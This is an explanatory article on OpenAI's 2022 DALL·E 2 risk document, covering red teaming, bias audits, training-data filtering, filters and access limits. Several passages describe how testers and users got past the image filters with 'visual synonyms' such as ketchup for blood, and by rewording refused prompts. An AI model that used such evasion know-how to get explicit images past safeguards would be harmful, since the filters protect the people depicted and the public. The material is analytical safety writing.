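# OpenAI's "DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations" (April 2022)

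## What the document is and how it was made

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, published *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations* in April 2022. The document is about the possible harms of DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model, which produces an image from a written description called a prompt. It accompanied the Preview, a limited, non-commercial release of the model that began the same month. About 400 people had access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). They were OpenAI's employees and board members, plus academics and creative professionals whom the company had picked.

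The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, lists the document under *Incident 179* as one of three reports on DALL·E 2. The entry describes harms ranging from deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and explicit pictures, to gender and racial bias. "DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations" calls its findings "initial" in its opening sentence, which was fair because OpenAI had brought in outside testers only that February.

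### What DALL·E 2 could do

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022. In *Move over, Photoshop*, Kahn (2022) gave the example prompt "a corgi on a beach", which produced a photorealistic picture in the style of an old photograph. The first DALL·E, from January 2021, had produced images of 256 × 256 pixels. The new version produced images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and when OpenAI asked evaluators to compare the two, 88.8% preferred DALL·E 2 for photorealism and 71.7% for how well the picture matched the caption, according to OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*.

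Users could also start from an existing picture. With inpainting, they could change part of an image by describing what should appear there. In a New York Times report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the OpenAI researcher Alex Nichol erased a trumpet from a picture of a teddy bear and asked for a guitar, which appeared between the bear's arms. The system could also make variations of a picture or blend two pictures into one, as Engadget's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produces fantastical images of most anything you can imagine* reported at the launch. These functions matter for a study of risk because the starting picture may be a photograph of something real.

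*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages that turn a prompt into a picture. The system builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI network that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. One model, the prior, takes the caption and generates the embedding of an image that could fit it. Another, the decoder, produces an image to match that embedding. The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step. If y is the caption, z the image embedding and x the image, then P(x|y) = P(x|z, y) P(z|y), where the prior supplies P(z|y) and the decoder supplies P(x|z, y). The decoder's image is only 64 by 64 pixels, so two more models enlarge it, first to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side, without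 using the caption. A caption such as "a lawyer" fits many pictures, and these models determine whatever the caption leaves open, including what the lawyer looks like.

DALL·E 2 uses the same components to make variations of an existing picture, without a caption. CLIP converts the picture into an embedding, and the decoder turns the embedding back into a picture with some randomness added. The new picture keeps whatever the embedding captured, such as a clock in a surrealist painting, but lesser details change.

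Ramesh and colleagues found that DALL·E 2 often attached attributes to the wrong objects. For example, it mixed up the colours when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. It also garbled written words and lost detail in busy scenes. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* describes similar trouble. After half an hour of trying, its author, an early user, could get New York with a pirate ship, or dogs in Roman uniform with spyglasses, but not all of it in one image. These weaknesses would also have hindered a forger who needed a legible sign or a precise arrangement of people. Even so, Ramesh and colleagues judged that DALL·E 2 carried more risk than GLIDE, OpenAI's previous image model, because it performed better. They wrote that as such models mature, their images show fewer signs of their origin, making it easier to mistake generated images for authentic ones, or the reverse.

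### Authors, dates and versions

Ramesh and colleagues gave the model's risks two short paragraphs at the end of a long technical paper. They wrote that such a model has to be assessed in context, including its training data, its guardrails and who will have access, and referred readers to a "preliminary analysis" by Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. That analysis is the *Risks and Limitations* document. OpenAI's product page credits the first four under communications, policy, legal, operations, safety and security, thanks Sastry separately, and lists none of the five under research. The people who wrote about the risks were therefore not the people who had built the model, but the document was still OpenAI's account of its own product.

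OpenAI posted the text on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in a repository named "dalle-2-preview". The file is named "system-card.md", which does not match the title, and this has led to some confusion about what kind of document it is. Vox called it a model card, while OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from 2023, links to it as the system card for DALL·E 2.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of the repository to 30 March 2022, a week before the announcement. It dates the last change to 2:45 a.m. UTC on 20 July 2022, which was the evening of 19 July in California. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a much larger public, as a beta, on 20 July. The index showed no later change when it was last updated, in April 2025, so the online text has not changed since the beta began. It may differ from the text that readers saw in April 2022, but the index doesn't show what changed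 in July, and the edit may have been to another file in the repository.

The uncertainty matters because the product changed in the meantime. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that the company had improved its text filters by 18 May. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique, introduced later in the Preview, that altered pictures of people when the prompt specified neither race nor gender. A sentence about filters or pictures of people could therefore be true of the April system and false of the July one. Vox quoted the document in the first weeks, when the Preview still had about 400 users, so the early wording of at least that passage is known.

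OpenAI's own dates also conflict. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the start of the Preview to March 2022, while an archived copy of the same page, OpenAI (2022), dates it to April. The March version also dates the beta to June, while the product page dates it to July, so the March version's dates appear to be a month early. Both copies list 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users" at the start, half of Vox's figure. The employees and board members in Vox's count may account for the difference.

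### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that describes one trained model's intended use, performance and limits. A system card covers the whole product, including filters, access rules and monitoring as well as the model. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), puts both in one family of structured disclosures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as an algorithm or statistical model that has learned from data to make predictions or decisions. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as software, hardware and interfaces, which work together to produce an output.

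The DALL·E line illustrates the distinction. For the first DALL·E, OpenAI wrote a model card for the image encoder, the component that converts a picture into a compact code. A reader couldn't learn from that card whether a stranger could use DALL·E to make a violent picture, because the encoder processes pictures, not prompts. For DALL·E 2, the answer depended on several measures that OpenAI lists on its product page. The company had removed the most explicit images from the training data. Its filters could refuse a prompt or an uploaded picture before the system generated anything, and automated systems and human staff monitored use. During the Preview, the stranger would also have needed OpenAI's permission to use the system. Of these measures, only the removal of training images concerns the model itself and would naturally belong in a model card, even one for the whole of DALL·E 2.

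By this test, the file name is right and Vox's label is wrong. Ramesh and colleagues describe the document as an analysis of the Preview platform. One passage that Vox quotes is also about a harm that would come from releasing the product rather than from any of its components. By showing what the technology can do, the Preview could lead others to invest more in similar tools.

The drawback of this broader scope is that a system card can go out of date in an afternoon if someone adjusts a filter, whereas a model card stays accurate as long as the model doesn't change. This is another reason to want to know what changed in the repository in July.

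### The red team

Much of the evidence came from an external red team, a group of people from outside OpenAI whom the company asked to find the system's flaws and possible misuses. Vox reports that OpenAI invited 23 external researchers in February 2022, at most nine weeks before the launch. Their main suggestions included releasing the system only to trusted users at first. OpenAI had carried out preliminary risk assessments for the text generator GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, but according to Ahmad and colleagues, it began using external red teams for major releases with DALL·E 2.

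Lama Ahmad, one of the document's authors, gave the fullest statement on how OpenAI chose people. In a KQED interview, Ahmad said that before the release OpenAI had worked with researchers at universities and with civil society organisations that had been "thinking deeply about these problems", and named disinformation, bias, harmful imagery around children and violent content. This description may include more people than the 23, and Ahmad gave no rule for selecting them, but it suggests that OpenAI looked for people who already studied a known kind of harm.

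Choosing testers this way affects what a red team finds. OpenAI acknowledged this a year later in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It had chosen GPT-4's testers for their research or experience in particular risk areas, and it conceded that this favoured people with higher education or industry experience and probably influenced both what they probed and how they interpreted the results. Nothing in the accounts of the DALL·E 2 red team suggests that it avoided the same bias. A disinformation specialist, for example, will try fake news photographs but may never type a prompt that a bullied teenager would recognise as dangerous.

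What the tests show also depends on which version the testers used. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access, from a bare model without safeguards, which shows what the model can do, to the finished product, which shows what gets past the safeguards. They do not specify which kind the 23 researchers had, but at least some of the testing must have taken place before release and on a version that already had safeguards. In one of their examples, red teamers got around the existing defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", harmless descriptions of things that look like filtered content, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment.

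Vox describes the testers' task as finding as many flaws and vulnerabilities as possible so that OpenAI could improve the system. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when the aim is to discover new risks, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them explore freely. They cite inpainting in 2022 as a new form of interaction for which outside testers were particularly valuable. This reasoning is sensible because a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a score, requires someone to know in advance what to measure, and nobody had much experience of how people would use a tool that let them erase part of an image and describe what should replace it.

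Open-ended testing of this kind is good at establishing that a failure exists, because one image that should have been blocked is enough to show it. Deliberate search is also the practical way to find rare failures. For example, if a fault appears once in 100,000 ordinary images, someone who generates 1,000 of them has about a 99% chance of never seeing it, whereas a tester who suspects the fault can search for it directly. Such a fault would still matter at scale. According to OpenAI, users of the Preview had created more than 3 million images by 18 May, enough for the fault to have appeared about 30 times.

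Red teaming reveals little about how often DALL·E 2 fails in ordinary use, because red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. Their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate for an artist making album covers, for example. The 23 red teamers could also try only a limited number of prompts, so a fault they didn't find may still exist. OpenAI wrote that its qualitative testing of GPT-4 was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks", and the reasons apply equally to DALL·E 2.

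The first measured rate of violations came from the Preview itself. In the May update, OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content policy, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. Together, these figures imply fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such images. The red team could not have measured such a rate. However, the figure leaves out any violations that the systems missed, and it comes from users whom OpenAI had admitted because it trusted them, so the rate among the general public could have been much higher.

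## Bias: stereotypes, and how filtering made them worse

*Risks and Limitations* included sample images for lawyers and flight attendants, which Vox reproduced as examples of gender and racial bias. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI disclosed at launch that the model showed flight attendants as women and judges as men. The harm is that when a prompt names a job but not race or gender, the model defaults to a stereotype of who does that job.

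An image model can also show too few people from a group, whatever the job. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, found that Black people appeared in 2% of DALL·E 2's portraits of occupations, although they make up 12.6% of US workers. This would be a problem even if those portraits were spread evenly across high-status and low-status jobs.

Filters can also do harm by refusing ordinary requests about some groups more often than others. The evidence comes from systems other than DALL·E 2. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, warn that keyword filters have disproportionately affected marginalised groups in other settings and could do the same when applied to image prompts. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites earlier studies in which the chatbots ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash moderated female-specific content more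 strictly than male-specific content. Violent pictures of men were also easier to obtain than comparable pictures of women.

Reducing one of these harms can increase another, as OpenAI found when it tried to protect women from sexual images.

### Fewer sexual images, fewer women

According to Vox, OpenAI's researchers wanted to remove sexual content from the training data because it could harm women disproportionately. After they filtered it out, DALL·E 2 generated fewer images of women in general, a harm that Vox calls "erasure". OpenAI published the details in a June 2022 post on how it had altered the training data.

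The experiment in that post used GLIDE, DALL·E 2's predecessor. OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on the same data with sexual and violent images filtered out. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

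OpenAI suggested two causes. More of the pictures of women in the data might be sexualised, even if women and men appeared about equally often. The filters might also be biased and mistake harmless pictures of women for sexual ones. OpenAI had set the filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate the content policy. Many of the removed pictures of women were therefore probably ordinary photographs.

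OpenAI also measured the effect on a larger scale by checking word frequencies in the captions, which the filters had not used. Filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have made up about 48% of their combined uses afterwards. This is a small shift compared with the change in the generated images of chief executives, though the size of that change is unknown because OpenAI did not report how many it generated. Filtering may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women at work, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance in its data.

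### Reweighting the data

OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. An illustration with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes more of the dogs:

| Invented example | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Images after filtering | 90 | 60 |
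| Weight for each image | 100/90 = 1.11 | 100/60 = 1.67 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 100 |

Without the weights, a model trained on the filtered set would tend to produce three cats for every two dogs. Each weight multiplies its image's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, so a weight of 2 has the same effect as including the image twice.

OpenAI's real dataset had hundreds of millions of images and no list of categories to count. The company therefore trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal samples from each. The weight for an image x was

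w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, dogs make up 50% of the unfiltered set and 40% of the filtered one, so each dog would get a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and each cat 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. These weights are smaller than those in the table, but the balance depends only on their ratio, and a dog still counts 1.5 times as much as a cat.

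OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would classify every surviving image as one that had passed and give them all the same weight, which would leave the imbalance uncorrected. A cruder classifier responds to broad categories, and the imbalance is between those categories.

After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples where bias had appeared. In the weighted captions, the reductions of 14% and 6% became 1% and −1% (a slight increase). OpenAI lists "man" and "woman" in the opposite order from the earlier figures, so it is unclear which result belongs to which word, but either way the gap between them shrank from eight percentage points to two. Most of the other keywords OpenAI checked also improved.

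Reweighting corrects only the bias that the filter added. If the original set had contained 150 cats and 50 dogs, perfect reweighting would have restored a ratio of three to one. Similarly, the unfiltered GLIDE model already favoured men for "a ceo", and reweighting is meant to restore that level of bias. OpenAI acknowledged this and said that biases in the original data were outside the scope of the post.

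For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. It said it did this to enlarge the training set and reduce bias against generating women.

### Words added to prompts

In July 2022 OpenAI introduced a technique to address the stereotyped defaults in images generated from prompts such as "firefighter", which specify neither race nor gender. OpenAI said the images would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

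That ratio shows little about how well the new system did, because OpenAI gave no baseline. The ratio would be the same whether the share of users who said so rose from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. Assuming that "12x" compares shares, the starting share was at most 8.3%, since no share can exceed 100%. The old system therefore did very badly on this test, but the new one could have been anywhere between poor and excellent. The test may also have been easy to pass, since DALL·E 2 produced images in batches of four and a user might have said yes to a batch of three White men and one Black woman.

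OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found clues in the images. In New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research describes asking for "a person holding a sign that says", with nothing after it, and getting a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". The obvious explanation was that the system had added a word to the end of the prompt and the model had put it on the sign. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that coherent text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

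Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster". That is fair, because the model's learned associations stayed the same, but the change could still alter the pictures people got when they asked for a firefighter, and it required no retraining. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, a criticism that is harder to answer. An outsider who tested DALL·E 2 after July couldn't tell how much of a result came from the model and how much from hidden words. OpenAI also declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

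Adding words to prompts also has side effects. For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts, partly to specify more diverse people. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

### Audits of DALL·E 2

The most detailed outside tests came after the July change, so they measure the model and the added words together. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) generated 408 images with each of DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in October 2022. Each set had 12 portraits for each of 32 traits, arranged in opposing pairs such as "powerless" and "powerful", and 24 images from the plain prompt "portrait of a person". They labelled every image themselves.

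DALL·E 2 produced more men than women whether the traits in the prompt were flattering or not. Its skin colours were more evenly distributed than those of the other two systems, and words such as "threatening" and "untrustworthy" tended to produce lighter skin, contrary to the stereotype Fraser and colleagues had expected. In all three systems, however, "poor" tended to produce men with darker skin. They call their results preliminary because the sample was small and the prompts varied little.

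The surplus of men is odd if OpenAI's system was adding genders to prompts in line with the world's population, which is about half female. "Portrait of a person" doesn't specify a gender, so it seems like the kind of prompt the system would change. Perhaps the system added words to only some prompts, or the model did not always follow them.

Luccioni and colleagues ran a broader study and found a larger bias. They generated portraits for 146 occupations with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, then used another model to caption the images. Among the gendered captions for DALL·E 2's images, only 20% mentioned a woman, compared with 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. According to US labour statistics, women hold 47% of these jobs.

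Captioning models are biased too, so Luccioni and colleagues also compared the images directly. They made reference pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted these into 24 groups by visual similarity, and checked which group each occupational portrait most resembled. They ranked the occupations by the share of workers who are women and divided the list into fifths. In the middle fifth, where 47% of workers are women, only 6% of DALL·E 2's portraits fell into groups associated with the word "woman". In the fifth with the most women, where 87% of workers are women, 56% did. These percentages measure resemblance rather than the number of women shown, but the pattern fits the document's examples. DALL·E 2 followed the real division of labour and exaggerated it in favour of men.

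For race, by contrast, between 3% and 5% of DALL·E 2's portraits fell into groups associated with "Black", whether Black people held 5% of the jobs or 22%. This looks more like general under-representation than a stereotype about particular jobs, and it agrees with the 2% that Zhou and colleagues found.

It is harder to reconcile with the more even skin colours in Fraser and colleagues' images. Fraser's team asked for personal traits, while Luccioni's asked for occupations. OpenAI may also have changed the system between the two studies. Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's interface, and they note that they could not control for words added to their prompts or be sure that they were testing the same model from day to day.

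Another early study, by Bianchi and colleagues, found that the guardrails on models like DALL·E did not lessen the impact of stereotyped associations, according to Naik and Nushi's *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023). The audits confirm the gender bias that the document showed with a few sample images, and they measure it. They also found racial bias, though their results differed on how strong it was.

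### DALL·E 3 and later models

Results for DALL·E 3 look much better overall, but particular prompts still produce strong stereotypes. In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated 100 images for each of 28 prompts, and one researcher labelled all 2,800. Of the people shown, 48% were male and 47% White. The near-even split between men and women averages prompts that lean in opposite directions. For a person in a corporate meeting, 76% of the images showed women. For a "corrupt" person, all of them showed men, and 93% showed White people.

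OpenAI's own tests of the same model gave a very different average. The company's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which introduced a new image generator inside ChatGPT, reported that DALL·E 3's images of individuals were 86% male and 90% White, compared with 79% and 67% for the new generator. OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and checked whether more than one gender appeared. This is a better test of a stereotyped default than an overall average, because a surplus of men for one prompt cannot cancel a surplus of women for another. More than one gender appeared for only 35% of the prompts about individuals with DALL·E 3 and 46% with the new generator, so even the improved system produced 20 people of the same gender for more than half of the prompts.

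The two studies of DALL·E 3 used different prompts, which may explain much of the gap between 48% and 86% male. Balestri's audit, from early 2026, shows how much a small change of wording can matter. It tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on four phrases, with 400 images per phrase from each model, and used software to classify the faces. GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 28% of the time for "someone", so its average of 71% male depends on the choice of phrases. Gemini produced women in 94% of its images. Race hardly varied, as 97% of the people from GPT Image 1.5 and 96% of those from Gemini were White.

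Newer models are not reliably fairer either. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, 81% in the third and 70% in the fourth. Women make up 48% of US scientists but at most 18% of the scientists in any version's images. They also generated 100 images of five of the occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and reported 68.5% men, against 84.5% for Stable Diffusion. They treat that comparison as exploratory, and 68.5% cannot be an exact share of 100 images.

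The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), which covers one of OpenAI's newer image models, reports how often unsafe images get past the safeguards in categories such as sexual content, hate and violence. It gives no figures on the race or gender of the people shown when a prompt specifies neither.

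## Explicit images, harassment, disinformation and the limits on use

DALL·E 2 could still produce explicit images despite the filter that had reduced its pictures of women. *Risks and Limitations* says the model could generate images that showed or suggested nudity or sexual content, hate, or violence, all of which OpenAI called "explicit" for short. An early user quotes the passage in *or, of assumptions, biases and filters*, an essay about their first week with the Preview.

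OpenAI had filtered the training data for only part of what that definition covers. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, its June 2022 post on the training data, describes filters for graphic violence and sexual content but none for hate. For each category, OpenAI trained a classifier on a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep. People then labelled images the classifier had flagged, to correct its false positives, and images similar to those it tended to miss. OpenAI accepted many false positives in the final filters because it could train the model on more data later but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. OpenAI gave no figure for how much filtering reduced explicit content in its GLIDE experiment.

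Filtering the training data also helps with explicit images that users didn't request. OpenAI called these "spurious content", according to TOPBOTS, an AI publication that summarised the document in 2022. An input filter, which checks prompts and uploads, can't prevent them, because nothing is wrong with the prompt.

### Visual synonyms

Visual synonyms are words for permitted things that look like prohibited ones. OpenAI's example was ketchup, which can look like blood in a picture. Removing violent photographs from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn what ketchup looks like from other photographs. Blocking the word "ketchup" would also block harmless requests, such as a hamburger with ketchup, and people would find another red liquid.

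OpenAI wrote that an effective defence would need prompt classifiers trained on the content that prompts produce, as well as on explicit language. In practice, this would mean generating and checking images from many prompts, then training the classifier to recognise descriptions that tend to produce explicit images. OpenAI had strengthened its defences against sexual visual synonyms before the launch but still described the general problem as unsolved.

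The defences seem to have worked fairly well. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in autumn 2022 that they knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive content from DALL·E 2. They had seen Reddit posts by people who tried to make pornography with crafty wording, failed, and often lost their accounts. They also list among OpenAI's measures a filter on finished images, which can catch some visual synonyms because it checks the picture rather than the words. Their evidence is anecdotal, though, and people who succeeded had a reason to keep quiet.

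The input filter also blocked innocent requests. The early user who wrote the essay received a policy warning after asking for a picture in the style of the painter Pissarro, and suspected that the first four letters of the name had triggered it. "Moby Dick" triggered the same warning, so the user asked for a big blue whale instead, a visual synonym, and got the picture. Rewording a refused prompt is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

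Other false alarms could do more damage. In a passage quoted by TOPBOTS, OpenAI warned that its filters might block or flag prompts from some marginalised people, including those with disabilities or mental health conditions, more often than other people's prompts. It called this an indignity that could also affect what people see as acceptable in public discourse. Mike Cook, also quoted by TOPBOTS, called the wording "bizarrely detached", as if some outside force were making the system exist. His criticism is reasonable, since OpenAI had chosen the filters and could change them.

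### Photographs of real people

Images that are not explicit can also be used for harassment. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an academic overview that cites the OpenAI document, warns that generated images can easily be used to harass people, especially with inpainting. If someone altered a photograph of a classmate this way, DALL·E 2 would match the new part to the surrounding textures, shadows and reflections. People could already do this with Photoshop, but *Year 2049*, a newsletter that covered the document in April 2022, pointed out that DALL·E 2 made it faster and required less skill.

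Filtering inputs for forbidden content is poorly suited to this risk. Adding a wine glass to most photographs is harmless, but a bully could add one to a picture of a recovering alcoholic and send it to the person's family. Detecting the harm would require information about who is in the photograph and that person's history with alcohol.

During the Preview, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, though they could still generate them. OpenAI's May update gave bias as the reason, although the request would also have made deception less likely. By July the system rejected uploads containing realistic faces, as well as attempts to create the likeness of public figures. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said in KQED's *The Cat Is Out of the Bag* that the company had barred uploads of people to combat misinformation and disinformation about them.

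A face filter works without identifying anyone, so the rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on harassment. But the filter also blocks harmless pictures, such as holiday photographs, and it doesn't protect people when a picture identifies them in another way, for example by showing their house.

OpenAI also examined the privacy risk that the model might reproduce photographs from its training data. It used an earlier model to generate images from 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies, almost all of them simple graphics rather than photographs. After OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, a new model produced no copies in the same test.

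### A harmless picture with a harmful use

In one of the document's examples of disinformation, someone shares a picture of happy people on a park bench to contradict reports of a military operation in the park. The picture contains no weapons, politicians or nudity, and the prompt is also innocent. No image filter can catch this use, because the same picture could illustrate a leaflet about the park. TOPBOTS gives a similar example, a picture of people walking peacefully near a famous building while something quite different is happening there.

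A generated picture of a park can mislead people if its caption gives a false place and time for the scene. An old photograph of the park could mislead them in the same way, but a generated picture can show whatever weather or crowd its creator wants, and nobody can expose it by finding the original. OpenAI could monitor what people made with DALL·E 2, but it couldn't see every caption they added after downloading an image.

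OpenAI's content policy dealt with this partly by banning whole subjects. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reproduces the policy as it stood in July 2022. The policy barred users from creating, uploading or sharing images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm", and listed eleven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public and personal health, and spam. Users also had to disclose the role of AI and respect other people's rights.

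Grimm argues that a ban on all political and health content runs against the public interest and suggests that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. It may have been, but there is also a safety argument. A company that can't see how people will use an image may choose to prohibit the subjects where deception would do the most damage. However, this rule blocks an honest political cartoon and still permits the park bench.

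Convincing fakes can also make people doubt genuine pictures. OpenAI wrote in the document that models like DALL·E 2 "could affect how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally", as BigDATAwire (2022) reported. Hany Farid, a deepfake expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that once any picture could be fake, people can dismiss real ones they dislike, a problem he called the "liar's dividend".

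Later wars provided evidence of both harms, though none that DALL·E 2 played a particular role. A 2023 report in the AI Incident Database found that researchers had seen relatively few AI fakes of the war between Israel and Hamas, but that the mere possibility of fakes was leading people to reject genuine images. By 2026, fakes were a larger part of the problem. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes AI-generated images of the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln burning. The images spread after Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked the ship, which the United States said was undamaged.

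### The restrictions on the Preview

Because no filter could deal with all these risks, OpenAI combined several kinds of restriction. Besides the content policy, filters and monitoring, The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* mentions limits on the number of images. Each measure helped with some risks and left others open:

| Restriction | Main risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
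|---|---|---|
| About 400 selected users | Deliberate misuse of any kind | Imitation by other developers |
| Non-commercial use only | Biased or faulty images in products | Harm done without a profit motive |
| Content policy | Explicit, harassing or deceptive images | Users who ignore it and escape detection |
| Input filters | Openly explicit prompts and forbidden uploads | Visual synonyms and harmless-looking pictures |
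| Limits on the number of images | Mass-produced disinformation or spam | Harassment, which may need only one image |
| Automated and human monitoring | Violations that get past the filters | What people do with an image elsewhere |
| Request not to share photorealistic faces | Biased or deceptive pictures of people | Users who don't comply |

Grimm, a user who gained access in late July, after the beta had begun, asked for a painting of a crucified pope by Francis Bacon, who had painted both popes and crucifixions. The system rejected the request with a notice that it "may not" follow the policy and that further violations could lead to suspension, without specifying which rule was at issue. Reports on Reddit suggested that users would lose their accounts after dozens of warnings in as many minutes, so they couldn't safely test where the limits were.

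Grimm considers this unjust, and it was at least unhelpful to artists with legitimate requests. But more precise warnings would also have helped anyone searching for visual synonyms, who could have learned from each refusal what to reword. OpenAI could have explained its rules better without revealing how the filter worked.

### What the May figures measured

The rates in the May update mean that, of every 100,000 images downloaded or publicly shared, fewer than 50 were flagged and at most about 15 were confirmed as violations. OpenAI deactivated accounts over confirmed violations.

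The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied these rates to all 3 million images that users had created by then and concluded that 450 violated the policy. But OpenAI's percentages covered only downloaded or publicly shared images, and OpenAI didn't publish how many of those there were. 450 is therefore an upper limit on confirmed violations in that group, and the true number was probably lower.

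These rates count only the violations OpenAI detected, so they are a poor measure of harm. The park-bench picture would have counted as acceptable even if it had misled thousands of people. A picture of an obscene gesture could count as a violation without hurting anyone, because the policy prohibited those too. The rate could also have risen because OpenAI improved its detection, even if people behaved the same way.

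The figures are more useful for estimating the reviewers' workload. OpenAI said that in September 2022 users were making more than 2 million images a day. Even if users downloaded or shared every image, 2 million images would produce at most 1,000 flags and 300 confirmed violations a day at the May rates. A team of reviewers could handle that, but the calculation assumes the public would behave like the users OpenAI had selected, which is doubtful.

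### The argument over limited access

Limiting access was OpenAI's main safeguard during the Preview. According to the early user's essay, the company admitted only trusted users and reminded them directly of the rules. This makes sense when filters have known gaps, because a small group is easier to watch and carefully chosen members are less likely to look for the gaps. The policy also differed from the one for GPT-3, which OpenAI had let vetted companies use commercially while scholars were still studying its bias. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI policy researcher, had told Vox the year before that the GPT-3 approach might have to change for future models.

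Vox asked why OpenAI should release a flawed model. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the document, replied that a limited release would reveal problems that researchers couldn't predict, and that it was "valuable to get in contact with reality". Vox objected that many of the problems were already known. Many were, but OpenAI still learned from the Preview. Images that early users flagged helped it develop and evaluate the July change to pictures of people, and it improved its text filters within weeks. Limiting the Preview to trusted users made it safer, but those users couldn't provide much information about how malicious people would behave.

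A more serious objection is that a successful demonstration encourages imitators, who may be less careful. OpenAI conceded this in the document, writing that the Preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Brundage's argument about learning doesn't resolve this objection, and neither does a limit of 400 users, because other developers needed only to see the pictures and read the paper. Brundage also told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were excited to release DALL·E 2 because they saw others catching up. If so, similar models were coming anyway, but OpenAI was also helping to speed up their development.

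### Wider access and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI began to loosen its restrictions in May, when it said it would admit up to 1,000 people a week. In June it allowed realistic faces of invented people, according to Gizmodo (2022). On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced the largest change, invitations for 1 million people on the waitlist.

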